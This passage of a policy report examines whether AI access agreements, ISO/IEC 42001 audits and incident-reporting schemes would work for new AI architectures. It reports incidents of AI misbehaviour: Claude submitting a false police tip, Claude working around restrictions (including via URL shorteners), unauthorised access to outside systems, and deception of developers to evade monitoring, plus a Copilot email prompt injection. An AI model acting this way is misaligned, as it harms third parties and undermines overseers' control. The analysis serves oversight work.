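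Goemans and colleagues also want developers to retest models after release whenever someone publishes a better technique, and to forecast how far abilities might rise. Forecasts look most promising for gains from inference, where researchers have begun to find regular scaling curves. Officials would most need forecasts after a change of architecture, but those forecasts would be the least reliable because researchers would not yet have such curves for the new design.

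Other remedies place duties on someone or something other than the model:

- System governance covers the company that builds a product around a model. For the non-language agent, this could be the robot manufacturer, which knows how strong and fast the machine is.
- Entity governance covers the developer as an organisation, including its internal use of AI. It works poorly when development is spread among many people or when anyone can download the weights.
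- Agent governance limits what an AI agent may access and gives each agent an identity, so that investigators can trace what it did.
- Cloud governance asks companies that rent out computing power to check their customers or look for suspicious use. Privacy law and cost are serious obstacles. The low-compute learner's training run is also small enough to look like ordinary business.

The United States has begun to try entity governance without legal force. In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These promises would still make sense if OpenAI or Google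 switched to a continual learner, but they don't bind a company that hasn't signed.

Goemans and colleagues also recommend societal resilience measures, which limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Their example is a requirement for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Screening can stop a dangerous order whether a language model, a low-compute learner or a person designed the sequence. It is therefore useful even when nobody has examined a system early, although it doesn't give governments that early look.

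### What would reach a company new to government?

An access arrangement depends partly on its written terms and partly on people who have worked together and the equipment they have already set up.

| Part of the arrangement | In writing? | Would a new company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of access and confidentiality | Yes | Soon, because officials can reuse an existing agreement |
| Rules for covered frontier models | Yes, but unpublished | Only if the White House briefs the company |
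| Secure ways to share a model | In part, as general security requirements | No, both sides would have to set them up |
| Knowledge of how to run the model | Mostly not | No, the developer would have to teach the testers |
| Trust and personal contacts | No | No |

Agencies completed the August framework in 60 days, but signing up companies has taken much longer. Twenty months passed between the first two American agreements and the three announced in May 2026. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta still hadn't signed that June, when the White House was urging it to. Officials might move faster in an emergency, but these were among the best-known companies in the world.

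The government can also pressure companies it knows about. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. So cooperation is less voluntary for the leading developers than the order suggests, but officials can't pressure a company they haven't identified.

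A newcomer that wanted to cooperate would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules it couldn't read. Axios reported in September that even the companies that helped draft the framework were relying largely on memory of its text. The newcomer would also be dealing with a US institute that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Publishing an unclassified version of the framework would remove the first of these obstacles with little downside.

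Agreeing on secrecy would be harder. The Congressional Research Service warns that participating companies may face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data, and that federal systems holding such details could become targets for attackers. A thief who stole the low-compute learner's algorithm could train a copy for about $700,000, whereas training a copy of a leading language model from its stolen design would still take enormous computing power. The learner's developer would therefore have a stronger reason than today's large companies to keep officials out, and officials who had never worked with it would have to persuade it that they could protect the algorithm.

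## Do management standards and audits work whatever the architecture?

A company that builds a new kind of AI can follow a management standard before any official has heard of the company. Such a standard covers the company's processes, so a private certifier can check compliance without testing the AI system. The main management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

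The text of the standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A company that adopts it goes through a cycle:

1. **Scope.** The company decides which of its activities and AI systems the management system covers, and writes this down. It can leave out parts of the business.
2. **Risk assessment.** It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and how likely they are. A separate impact assessment considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.
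3. **Controls.** It chooses measures to reduce the risks and compares them with a reference list of 38 controls in Annex A. It can omit any control if it records why. Designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
4. **Internal audit.** At planned intervals, the company or someone it hires checks whether staff are following the standard and the company's own rules.
5. **Management review.** Senior managers examine the results and decide what to change. The company must also correct any failures to comply and deal with their causes.

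The standard sets no maximum level of risk. A company could comply while accepting a danger that most outsiders would find alarming, as long as it had assessed the danger and the right manager had approved it. *Controls and Implementation*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh, points out that the guidance on the controls also consists mostly of "should" statements and is not prescriptive in many areas.

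### What certifiers have to know

Companies can ask an outside body to certify that they meet the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*, adds requirements for these certifiers to the general rules for certifying management systems. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year of experience related to AI, which may fall within those four. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent practice in auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand the client's technology, including its algorithms.

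Certifiers can't advise their clients on AI management or carry out those clients' internal audits. A client may withhold confidential material, such as source code. The certifier then has to decide whether it can do an adequate audit without the material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client grants access.

These rules would let certifiers adapt to a new architecture fairly easily. They define a team's technical area by the type of AI, such as computer vision, or by its use, such as automated vehicles, so a certifier could hire roboticists to audit the developer of the non-language agent. The rules also allow for a shortage of experts. For up to two years after the year of publication, a team leader can have experience of three information-security audits instead of the three AI management audits otherwise required. A similar concession after an architectural shift would keep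 audits going, but some team leaders would have little experience of the new technology.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling of products, processes or services. It is evidence about how a company manages its AI, and customers shouldn't read it as a safety rating.

### Which requirements fit a system without language?

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which compares ISO/IEC 42001 with a testing framework from Singapore, lists the titles of ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls. None of the titles mentions language, text or a compute threshold. Six mention data, and several other controls best suit a company that finishes a model, tests it and then deploys it.

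| Requirement | Non-language agent | Continual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, policy, staff roles and management review | Apply unchanged | Apply unchanged |
| Risk and impact assessments | Same wording, but the company must consider new ways to cause harm | The company must repeat them as the system learns |
| Verification and validation | Require physical or simulated tests | Results describe the system at the time of the test |
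| Event logs | Record movements and sensor readings | Should also record what changed the system |
| Data quality, provenance and preparation | Fit recorded video well, and the agent's own practice less well | Fit best if someone can check the data before the system learns from it |
| Reporting of concerns, suppliers and customers | Apply unchanged | Apply unchanged |

The low-compute learner needs no special treatment, and its developer would have less training data to check. The standard's introduction warns that continual learners change their behaviour during use and need "special consideration" to keep that use responsible. The warning is general, so the company has to decide what that consideration involves.

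### How the American and European frameworks compare

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST has matched the framework's outcomes to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, and most have a close equivalent. Some of NIST's wording is more demanding, however. Under Measure 2.6, a system should be "demonstrated to be safe" before deployment and able to fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge.

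That outcome would apply to the non-language agent without any rewording, but the framework doesn't prescribe a test for it. Another outcome is for organisations to document the risks that they can't or won't measure. The developer of a new architecture could therefore follow the framework honestly by admitting that it couldn't measure the main danger, although this admission wouldn't make the system safe. NIST puts technology-specific advice in separate profiles. Its 2024 profile for generative AI covers risks such as confidently stated falsehoods, which a system without language can't produce. NIST could write another profile for physical agents without changing the main framework.

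The EU's quality-management standard is closer to product law. It was a draft until this summer, when European standards bodies published it as EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard helps providers of high-risk AI systems show that they meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality-management system. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

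ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The October 2025 draft of the European standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The draft also defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas ordinary quality management includes satisfying customers. A provider must plan how it will meet the Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, none of which depends on language.

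The European standard therefore leaves a company less freedom to choose its own goals, but it applies to a narrower group. It supports the duties for high-risk systems, which the July 2026 amendment postponed (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Machinery is largely exempt from those duties, so a factory robot run by the non-language agent might never need to meet the standard.

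### Why process rules might last

Supporters of process rules can point out that nearly everything in these documents would still apply after a change of architecture, because the documents hardly mention architecture. Any company can name a person responsible for risk, keep records and investigate its failures, whatever architecture its models use.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made a more general argument in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can require a company to use a particular technology, achieve a particular result, or plan how it will control its own risks. They called the third approach management-based regulation, and argued that it makes most sense when companies differ too much for a single technical rule and regulators can't easily measure the result. They developed the argument through cases such as food safety, chemical accidents and toxic pollution, without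 a statistical sample or an estimate of the effect.

Both conditions would probably hold just after an architectural shift, when developers would be trying different designs and officials would lack good tests. The developer would also know far more about its system than the government would, which is another reason to make the developer do the planning. But the argument depends on the company understanding its own risks reasonably well. A food manufacturer knows how bacteria get into meat, while the first developer of a continual learner might not know what its system could learn in a month.

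The obvious objection is that an auditor can approve a process without finding out whether the product is safe. This happened with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the company's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance and never examined the implants or the business records. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the company had been using industrial silicone. Because the company was deceiving its auditor, the case is weak evidence about honest developers, but testing the implants could have exposed the fraud.

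AI rules have a related weakness. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) assigned provisions from the NIST framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 to stages of development. Of the 11 provisions that mainly concerned data and training, 10 shaped decisions, such as which data to use. All 22 provisions on later stages required evidence, such as documents and logs. A company could therefore produce everything that auditors ask for after training, even though nobody outside had checked its most important choices. The classification depends on judgement, so other researchers might place some provisions differently. Batzolis and colleagues also note that some of their stages are specific to language models and would have to be modified for other kinds of AI.

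### Evidence from factories

Other industries have used process rules long enough for researchers to measure the results. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) studied laws in 14 American states that made manufacturers plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. The laws generally didn't force companies to carry out the plans. Bennear compared just over 31,000 plants across states with and without such laws, before and after adoption. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by about 30% more than other plants, but the effect was detectable only for the first six years or so. A likely explanation is that plants found cheap improvements when they began planning and had few left to make later. The plants reported their own releases, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting.

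In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard that works much like ISO/IEC 42001. They analysed 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and estimated that certified facilities spent about 25 fewer days a year out of compliance with air-pollution rules than they would have without certification. Better-run facilities may be more likely to seek certification. Potoski and Prakash used a statistical model to correct for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to test.

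The evidence on safety is less encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar companies that hadn't, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew by roughly a tenth more. Injury rates fell only slightly, and total injury costs didn't fall at all. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so the study didn't test safety management, but its results are a reason not to expect good management to produce safety automatically.

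Levine and Toffel later worked with Matthew Johnson to study inspections in which inspectors looked directly for hazards they knew how to recognize. The researchers compared 409 companies that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar companies that it could have chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than the certification studies.

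Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their certifier.

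The process rules that worked were in fields where outsiders could measure the results, which they cannot do in AI. Outsiders could count kilograms of chemicals or days out of compliance, so companies and researchers could see whether planning helped. The Gujarat experiment also depended on someone being able to measure the smoke again. Management standards would still make a developer more organised after a change of architecture, but it would be hard to know whether they had made it safer until someone could measure the danger.

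### Audits of AI developers

A few AI companies already have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one from Schellman, an American audit firm. Schellman's *The ISO 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024) says the format will be familiar to clients who know other ISO standards, apart from additions about AI's effects on people. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make a weapon of mass destruction. The certificate couldn't settle that question, which required experts in weapons and in language models.

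Auditors can learn more from a company's safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what level of capability will make it act, and what it will do. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to write one and to define levels of risk by what a model can do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These rules turn voluntary promises into statements that an outsider can check.

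SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier version of the bill would have required one every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The Code's independent evaluations go further, but they test the model and don't check whether the company kept its promises.

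Aidan Homewood and colleagues addressed this gap in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They propose that an independent reviewer check whether a company is following its own framework, and describe minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review. They expect reviews to improve compliance and increase trust, but acknowledge the cost, the risk of leaked secrets and possible damage to the company's reputation. Much of this review would work for any architecture. A reviewer can find out whether staff ran the promised tests before release, and whether the executives who approved the release saw the results.

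Even checking compliance can require technical judgement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had no evidence the model could do so. A reviewer would have had to interpret an ambiguous sentence in the framework and then judge how autonomous the model was.

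Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote more thorough audits. Its January 2026 paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four assurance levels, which differ in how much access auditors get and how confident they can be in their conclusions. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Level 4 is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because the higher levels need methods that don't exist yet.

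These levels would still describe audits well, since a level 1 audit of a robot controller would be as limited as a level 1 audit of a chatbot. But a method that gives level 2 assurance for language models might not give it for another architecture. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. A reviewer of such a report can read what a model wrote while it worked, but the non-language agent would produce no such text.

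If the architecture changed, the usefulness of the external audits promised under the White House accord would depend largely on whether the companies hired people who can examine the technology as well as the paperwork.

### What must an auditor understand to judge a threshold?

Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its system can help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon. An ordinary management auditor can confirm that the company tested for this and recorded the result. But the auditor has to know several other things to judge whether the system has crossed the threshold.

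The auditor first has to know what such a person could do without the system. That depends on people and chemistry, so the knowledge carries over to a new architecture. The auditor also has to know whether the tests brought out the system's full ability. For the non-language agent, that might mean knowing whether it had a suitable gripper and time to practise, and whether anybody had managed to communicate the goal to it. Finally, the auditor needs evidence linking test scores to how much the system would help in practice. An agent that handles glassware perfectly in a simulator may drop it in a laboratory, so researchers would have to measure the difference before an auditor could interpret the simulator's score.

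ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier to assemble these skills in a team, but its minimum of one year's experience related to AI doesn't guarantee them. A certifier would also struggle to hire people with these skills soon after an architectural shift, when most of the people who understood the system would work for its developer. An auditor who can't tell whether the system has crossed the threshold should be able to report that, which is hard to do with a pass-or-fail certificate. A company's framework should specify what happens after such a report, for example by requiring the stronger safeguards until someone can rule the danger out.

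### When does a changed system need a new audit?

ISO certificates normally last three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year. That schedule suits a management system, which changes slowly, but not conclusions about a continual learner's abilities, which can change between audits.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The continual learner's provider could describe in advance how the system will learn, and changes within that description wouldn't count as substantial modifications. This avoids a new assessment every night, but a broad description could allow the system to change a great deal without one.

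Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that even an update within the approved limits can make a system give a different answer to the same question. Users who had learned when to trust the system would then be mistaken. Telling them about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose monitoring the properties that make a system trustworthy and telling users only when a change in those properties passes a set threshold. They also describe the US Food and Drug Administration's approach to medical software that learns, in which the manufacturer specifies in advance what may change and how it will control and check the changes. An auditor could examine a similar plan for a continual learner that updated in batches. If it learned from every interaction, there would be no pause in which to test a change before it took effect.

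Under the EU's Code, a signatory must reassess a model's risks and update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as new capabilities or a serious incident, has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A rule triggered by evidence suits a changing system better than one triggered by new versions, although the company is the first to decide whether the grounds exist.

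Auditors could make the rule more precise by measuring how fast a system improves. If *s* is its latest score on a test of a dangerous skill, *L* is the score at which safeguards must change, and *r* is the fastest monthly increase so far, the result could be out of date after

(*L* − *s*) / *r* months.

A system that scored 40%, with a limit of 60% and gains of up to 5 points a month, would need another test within four months. With annual audits, it could be over the limit for eight months before anyone checked. The formula assumes that future gains will resemble past ones, which would be wrong if the system suddenly learned a new skill. A careful auditor would therefore test before the formula's deadline, and would require a new test whenever the developer changed the learning algorithm or gave the system new tools or a new body.

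## Would incident reports and harm categories outlast today's systems?

An audit can miss a danger that nobody knows how to measure. People who report an incident describe something that has already gone wrong, such as an injury or a break-in, and they can do so without understanding the AI system involved. Incident reporting schemes should therefore cope with a change of architecture better than most tests would. But a scheme's duty and channel for reporting, its categories for sorting reports, and the reports already collected could last for very different lengths of time.

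### Duties and deadlines

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California instead lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", a term New York's RAISE Act also uses.

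| Scheme | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | The same, plus 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours |
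| OECD framework and AI Incident Database | None, because reporting is voluntary |

Because of the July 2026 postponement, the first row will apply to little before December 2027. The developer of the low-compute learner would owe no reports to California or New York, since those states' reporting duties depend on the same compute threshold as their other rules. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination.

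The EU's triggers would work for any AI system because any system can kill someone or damage property. Three of California's four triggers would also work, since they require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk such as a very destructive cyberattack. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke deception. The non-language agent leaves no written reasoning to check for deception, so its developer would have to infer it from the agent's movements, for instance if the agent handled dangerous tools more carefully whenever a camera was on.

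If users fed the continual learner poisoned data and it then injured somebody, lawyers could argue over whether the users had made an unauthorised modification to its weights or had only used the product normally.

### Harm, technology and cause

The OECD's form is much more detailed than California's. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible fields from four existing resources, one of which covers recalls of ordinary consumer products, and kept 29. The framework is non-binding, according to the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*. Apart from administrative details such as the title and country, most of its fields describe one of three things:

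- **Harm:** how severe the event was, what type of harm it caused, whom it affected, and whether it involved critical infrastructure.
- **Technology:** the system's name and version, its task, how autonomously it acted, and whether the incident was linked to the model or its training data.
- **Cause:** whether the system caused the event, contributed to it or failed to act, whether someone used it wrongly, and how to reproduce the event.

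The OECD kept 6 of the 30 candidate technical fields, which covered data, models and tasks, compared with 23 of the other 58, and made none of those 6 mandatory. The seven mandatory fields are the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Someone could therefore complete a report about any of the three test systems, but they could do so without naming the system or its developer, which would make the report much less useful for preventing a repeat.

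The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which records harms and near misses and classifies them under two schemes. CSETv1, from Georgetown's CSET, has 70 fields and focuses on who suffered what harm, where and when. GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) has 18 fields and covers what a system was meant to do, which AI techniques it used and why it failed. GMF would go out of date faster, but it contains more of what an engineer would want to know.

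Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must analyse the root cause of a serious incident and describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. This wording also fits a robot well, with movements as outputs and camera images as inputs. California's form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The form is unlikely to become outdated, but officials would learn little from it about a new technology.

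### A false tip to the police

A minor incident from July 18, 2026 shows how the fields work in practice. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Its instructions told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide detectives.

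Anthropic found the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 by the department's account, and published its report two days later. California's law would not have required a report of the incident, and the EU's probably would not have either, because nobody came to serious harm. Even if the incident had qualified, a 15-day deadline would have made no difference, because it would have started on the day of discovery and Anthropic told the police nine days after that. Most of the delay came before discovery, during the 72 days when nobody noticed the tip.

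Suppose a developer lets the non-language agent practise on whatever objects it finds in an office building. The agent pulls a fire alarm, and a caretaker cancels the call before a fire engine leaves. As in Philadelphia, an AI system has sent a false report to an emergency service during a test, and someone or something has intervened before the report could do much damage. The table gives a plausible coding of both events.

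| Field | Describes | Claude's false tip | The agent's false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: severity | Harm | Hazard | Hazard |
| OECD: harm type | Harm | Public interest or critical infrastructure | The same |
| OECD: relation to the incident | Cause | Direct cause | Direct cause |
| OECD: autonomy | Technology | High | High |
| OECD: task | Technology | Content generation | "Other" |
| OECD: steps to reproduce | Cause | Give the model the same instructions and page | Rebuild the same physical scene |
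| GMF: method | Technology | Language model | Probably needs a new label |
| GMF: failure | Cause | Invented content, and no rule against submitting forms | Unknown at first |

Both events are hazards under the OECD's definitions, because they could plausibly have led to harm but didn't. The harm fields need no change. The OECD's list of tasks includes chatbots, forecasting and content generation but has no entry for physical movement, so the agent's alarm would go under "other". Adding an option would easily fix this.

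The cause is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of a suspect and that Claude left the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic concluded that the model was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but said its view might change. Investigators could form that theory because they had the model's words and its instructions. To explain why the agent pulled the fire alarm, they would have to replay the recordings with the handle's colour or position changed and count how often the agent still pulled it.

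Some of the labels companies have invented for language models would still be useful after a change of architecture. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four groups. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. That label would also fit a robot that climbed over a locked gate. One of the four groups, the use of URL-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool, has no obvious equivalent for a robot.

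### Who would notice?

Anthropic found its earlier and more serious incidents by searching records of what its models had written and done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth case was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

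The non-language agent would leave records of video, sensor readings and motor commands. A search for web addresses would find nothing, so the developer would need a different filter, perhaps one that picks out every moment when the agent touched a person or a forbidden object. Until the developer had one, the reporting duty would cover only incidents somebody happened to see.

Reports from the public would help here, since a victim can report harm without a transcript. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Their proposal would also give people a way to report the low-compute learner. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that researchers who generally support incident reporting propose different and even conflicting designs.

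### Medical devices that learn from data

The American reporting scheme for medical devices has had to take in a new technology. Its rules date from 1995 and were written with hardware such as stents and hip implants in mind. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The reports go into a Food and Drug Administration database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

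*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices that use machine learning to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, whereas the corresponding share for other devices was about 85%. Most of the reports came from a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes. Those products aren't necessarily worse than the rest. People may use them more often, which the database doesn't record, or their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

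The reports were also poor evidence of what had happened. About 91% described a malfunction, but many of these turned out to be user errors, such as using an expired test strip. Two reports described deaths, but there was no sign in either case that the device was the cause. Information on whether the reporter was a health professional was missing from 73% of the reports, compared with 43% for devices in general. Machine learning doesn't fully explain these gaps, since nine in ten reports about devices in general also lacked a location.

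The worst problem is that some failures don't look like events. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because an 80% forecast implies that one patient in five is healthy. The error becomes obvious only when someone adds up the results and finds 30 sick patients instead of the 80 the forecasts implied. A device can also become less accurate as its patients change, and the scheme provides no way to report that either.

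The categories are coarse too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 top-level kinds of device problem, only one of which covers software, AI or not. Recalls give another reason to doubt that reports catch everything. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Manufacturers sometimes recall products for faults that haven't hurt anyone, so the comparison is only suggestive.

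The duty to report and the reporting channel survived the new technology, since manufacturers kept sending reports, but the categories fitted it badly and the accumulated data had limited value. The continual learner would have the same problem as a drifting medical device, because it could become more dangerous gradually, without any single event that counted as an incident. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send quarterly updates on changes in training data and conditions of use, and a similar rule would suit the continual learner. The non-language agent would be easier for a scheme like MAUDE to cover, because a failure such as a robot dropping a patient is plainly a malfunction.

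### Software flaws and drones

A reporting system in computer security has lasted much better. The research organisation MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) in 1999 with a list of 321 flaws. Each publicly known flaw gets an identifier made up of a year and a serial number, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one. A flaw in any kind of product qualifies if an attacker could use it to read, alter or block access to something they shouldn't.

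The same CVE numbering now covers flaws in phones, web browsers and industrial equipment. Meltdown and Spectre, which exploited the design of processor chips, had CVE numbers from the time researchers disclosed them in January 2018. But MITRE's separate list of weakness types had no section on hardware design until February 2020. In June 2025 a CVE number went to a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot that let an attacker extract data by sending an email with hidden instructions.

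CVE has lasted partly because its numbers contain so little information about the flaws they identify. Separate organisations add severity scores and classifications, which they can revise without renumbering anything. The main technical failure was that the original format allowed only 9,999 numbers a year, which MITRE fixed in 2014 by permitting more digits. But the system still depends on federal funding, which it nearly lost in April 2025 before the government extended MITRE's contract at the last minute.

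A reporting scheme for AI could easily copy CVE's permanent numbers but not its definition of a vulnerability, because many AI failures involve no attacker and no specific flaw that a developer can patch. Claude's false tip, for example, wouldn't have qualified for a CVE number.

The American definition of an aircraft accident depended on people boarding the aircraft. An accident had to happen between the time anyone boarded intending to fly and the time everyone had got off. Nobody boards a drone, so in 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board added a definition of an unmanned aircraft accident, which had to happen between the time someone switched the system on for a flight and the time they switched it off. The new definition covered any death or serious injury, and substantial damage to drones of at least 300 pounds.

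The board acted six years before general rules for small commercial drones took effect in 2016. Those rules required operators to report serious injuries, and damage of more than $500 to other people's property, within 10 days. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots, which dates from 1976, added a separate form for drone operators in 2021. None of this required a new agency, and pilots kept reporting near misses to the same place. It helped that drones were easy to recognise as aircraft and that the Federal Aviation Administration already had authority over them.

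### Comparing old figures with new ones

New categories can make trends look different when nothing has changed in the world. Health statisticians have dealt with this repeatedly, because the World Health Organization revises its International Classification of Diseases every few decades. When the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth for deaths in 1999, officials took death certificates from 1996 and coded them under both. For each cause of death, they then calculated a comparability ratio:

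*C* = deaths from the cause under the new classification / deaths from it under the old one

*C* was about 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia and about 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease, because the new rules often assigned the same death a different underlying cause. A researcher who ignored this would have thought that pneumonia deaths suddenly fell by 30%. To compare the two periods, the researcher can multiply the older figure by *C*, so 1,000 pneumonia deaths under the old rules correspond to about 700 under the new ones.

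People who run AI incident schemes could likewise recode a few hundred old reports whenever they change their categories. They would need the original descriptions, as the American officials needed the certificates. The OECD's mandatory description field would make this possible. California exempts its incident reports from public-records requests, so only officials could recode them.

Double coding works when events move between categories that both exist. If the old classification had no category for a kind of failure, the ratio can't be calculated because its denominator is zero. The disease classification partly solves this by reserving a block of codes for new diseases. The World Health Organization used one of these codes for COVID-19 in early 2020, within weeks of identifying the virus, so countries could count cases without waiting for a full revision. The OECD's form has "other (specify)"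 options, which let people report a new kind of failure, but each person may describe it differently. A few reserved codes would let a scheme's coordinators give such failures a shared name within days.

### Can old incidents predict new failures?

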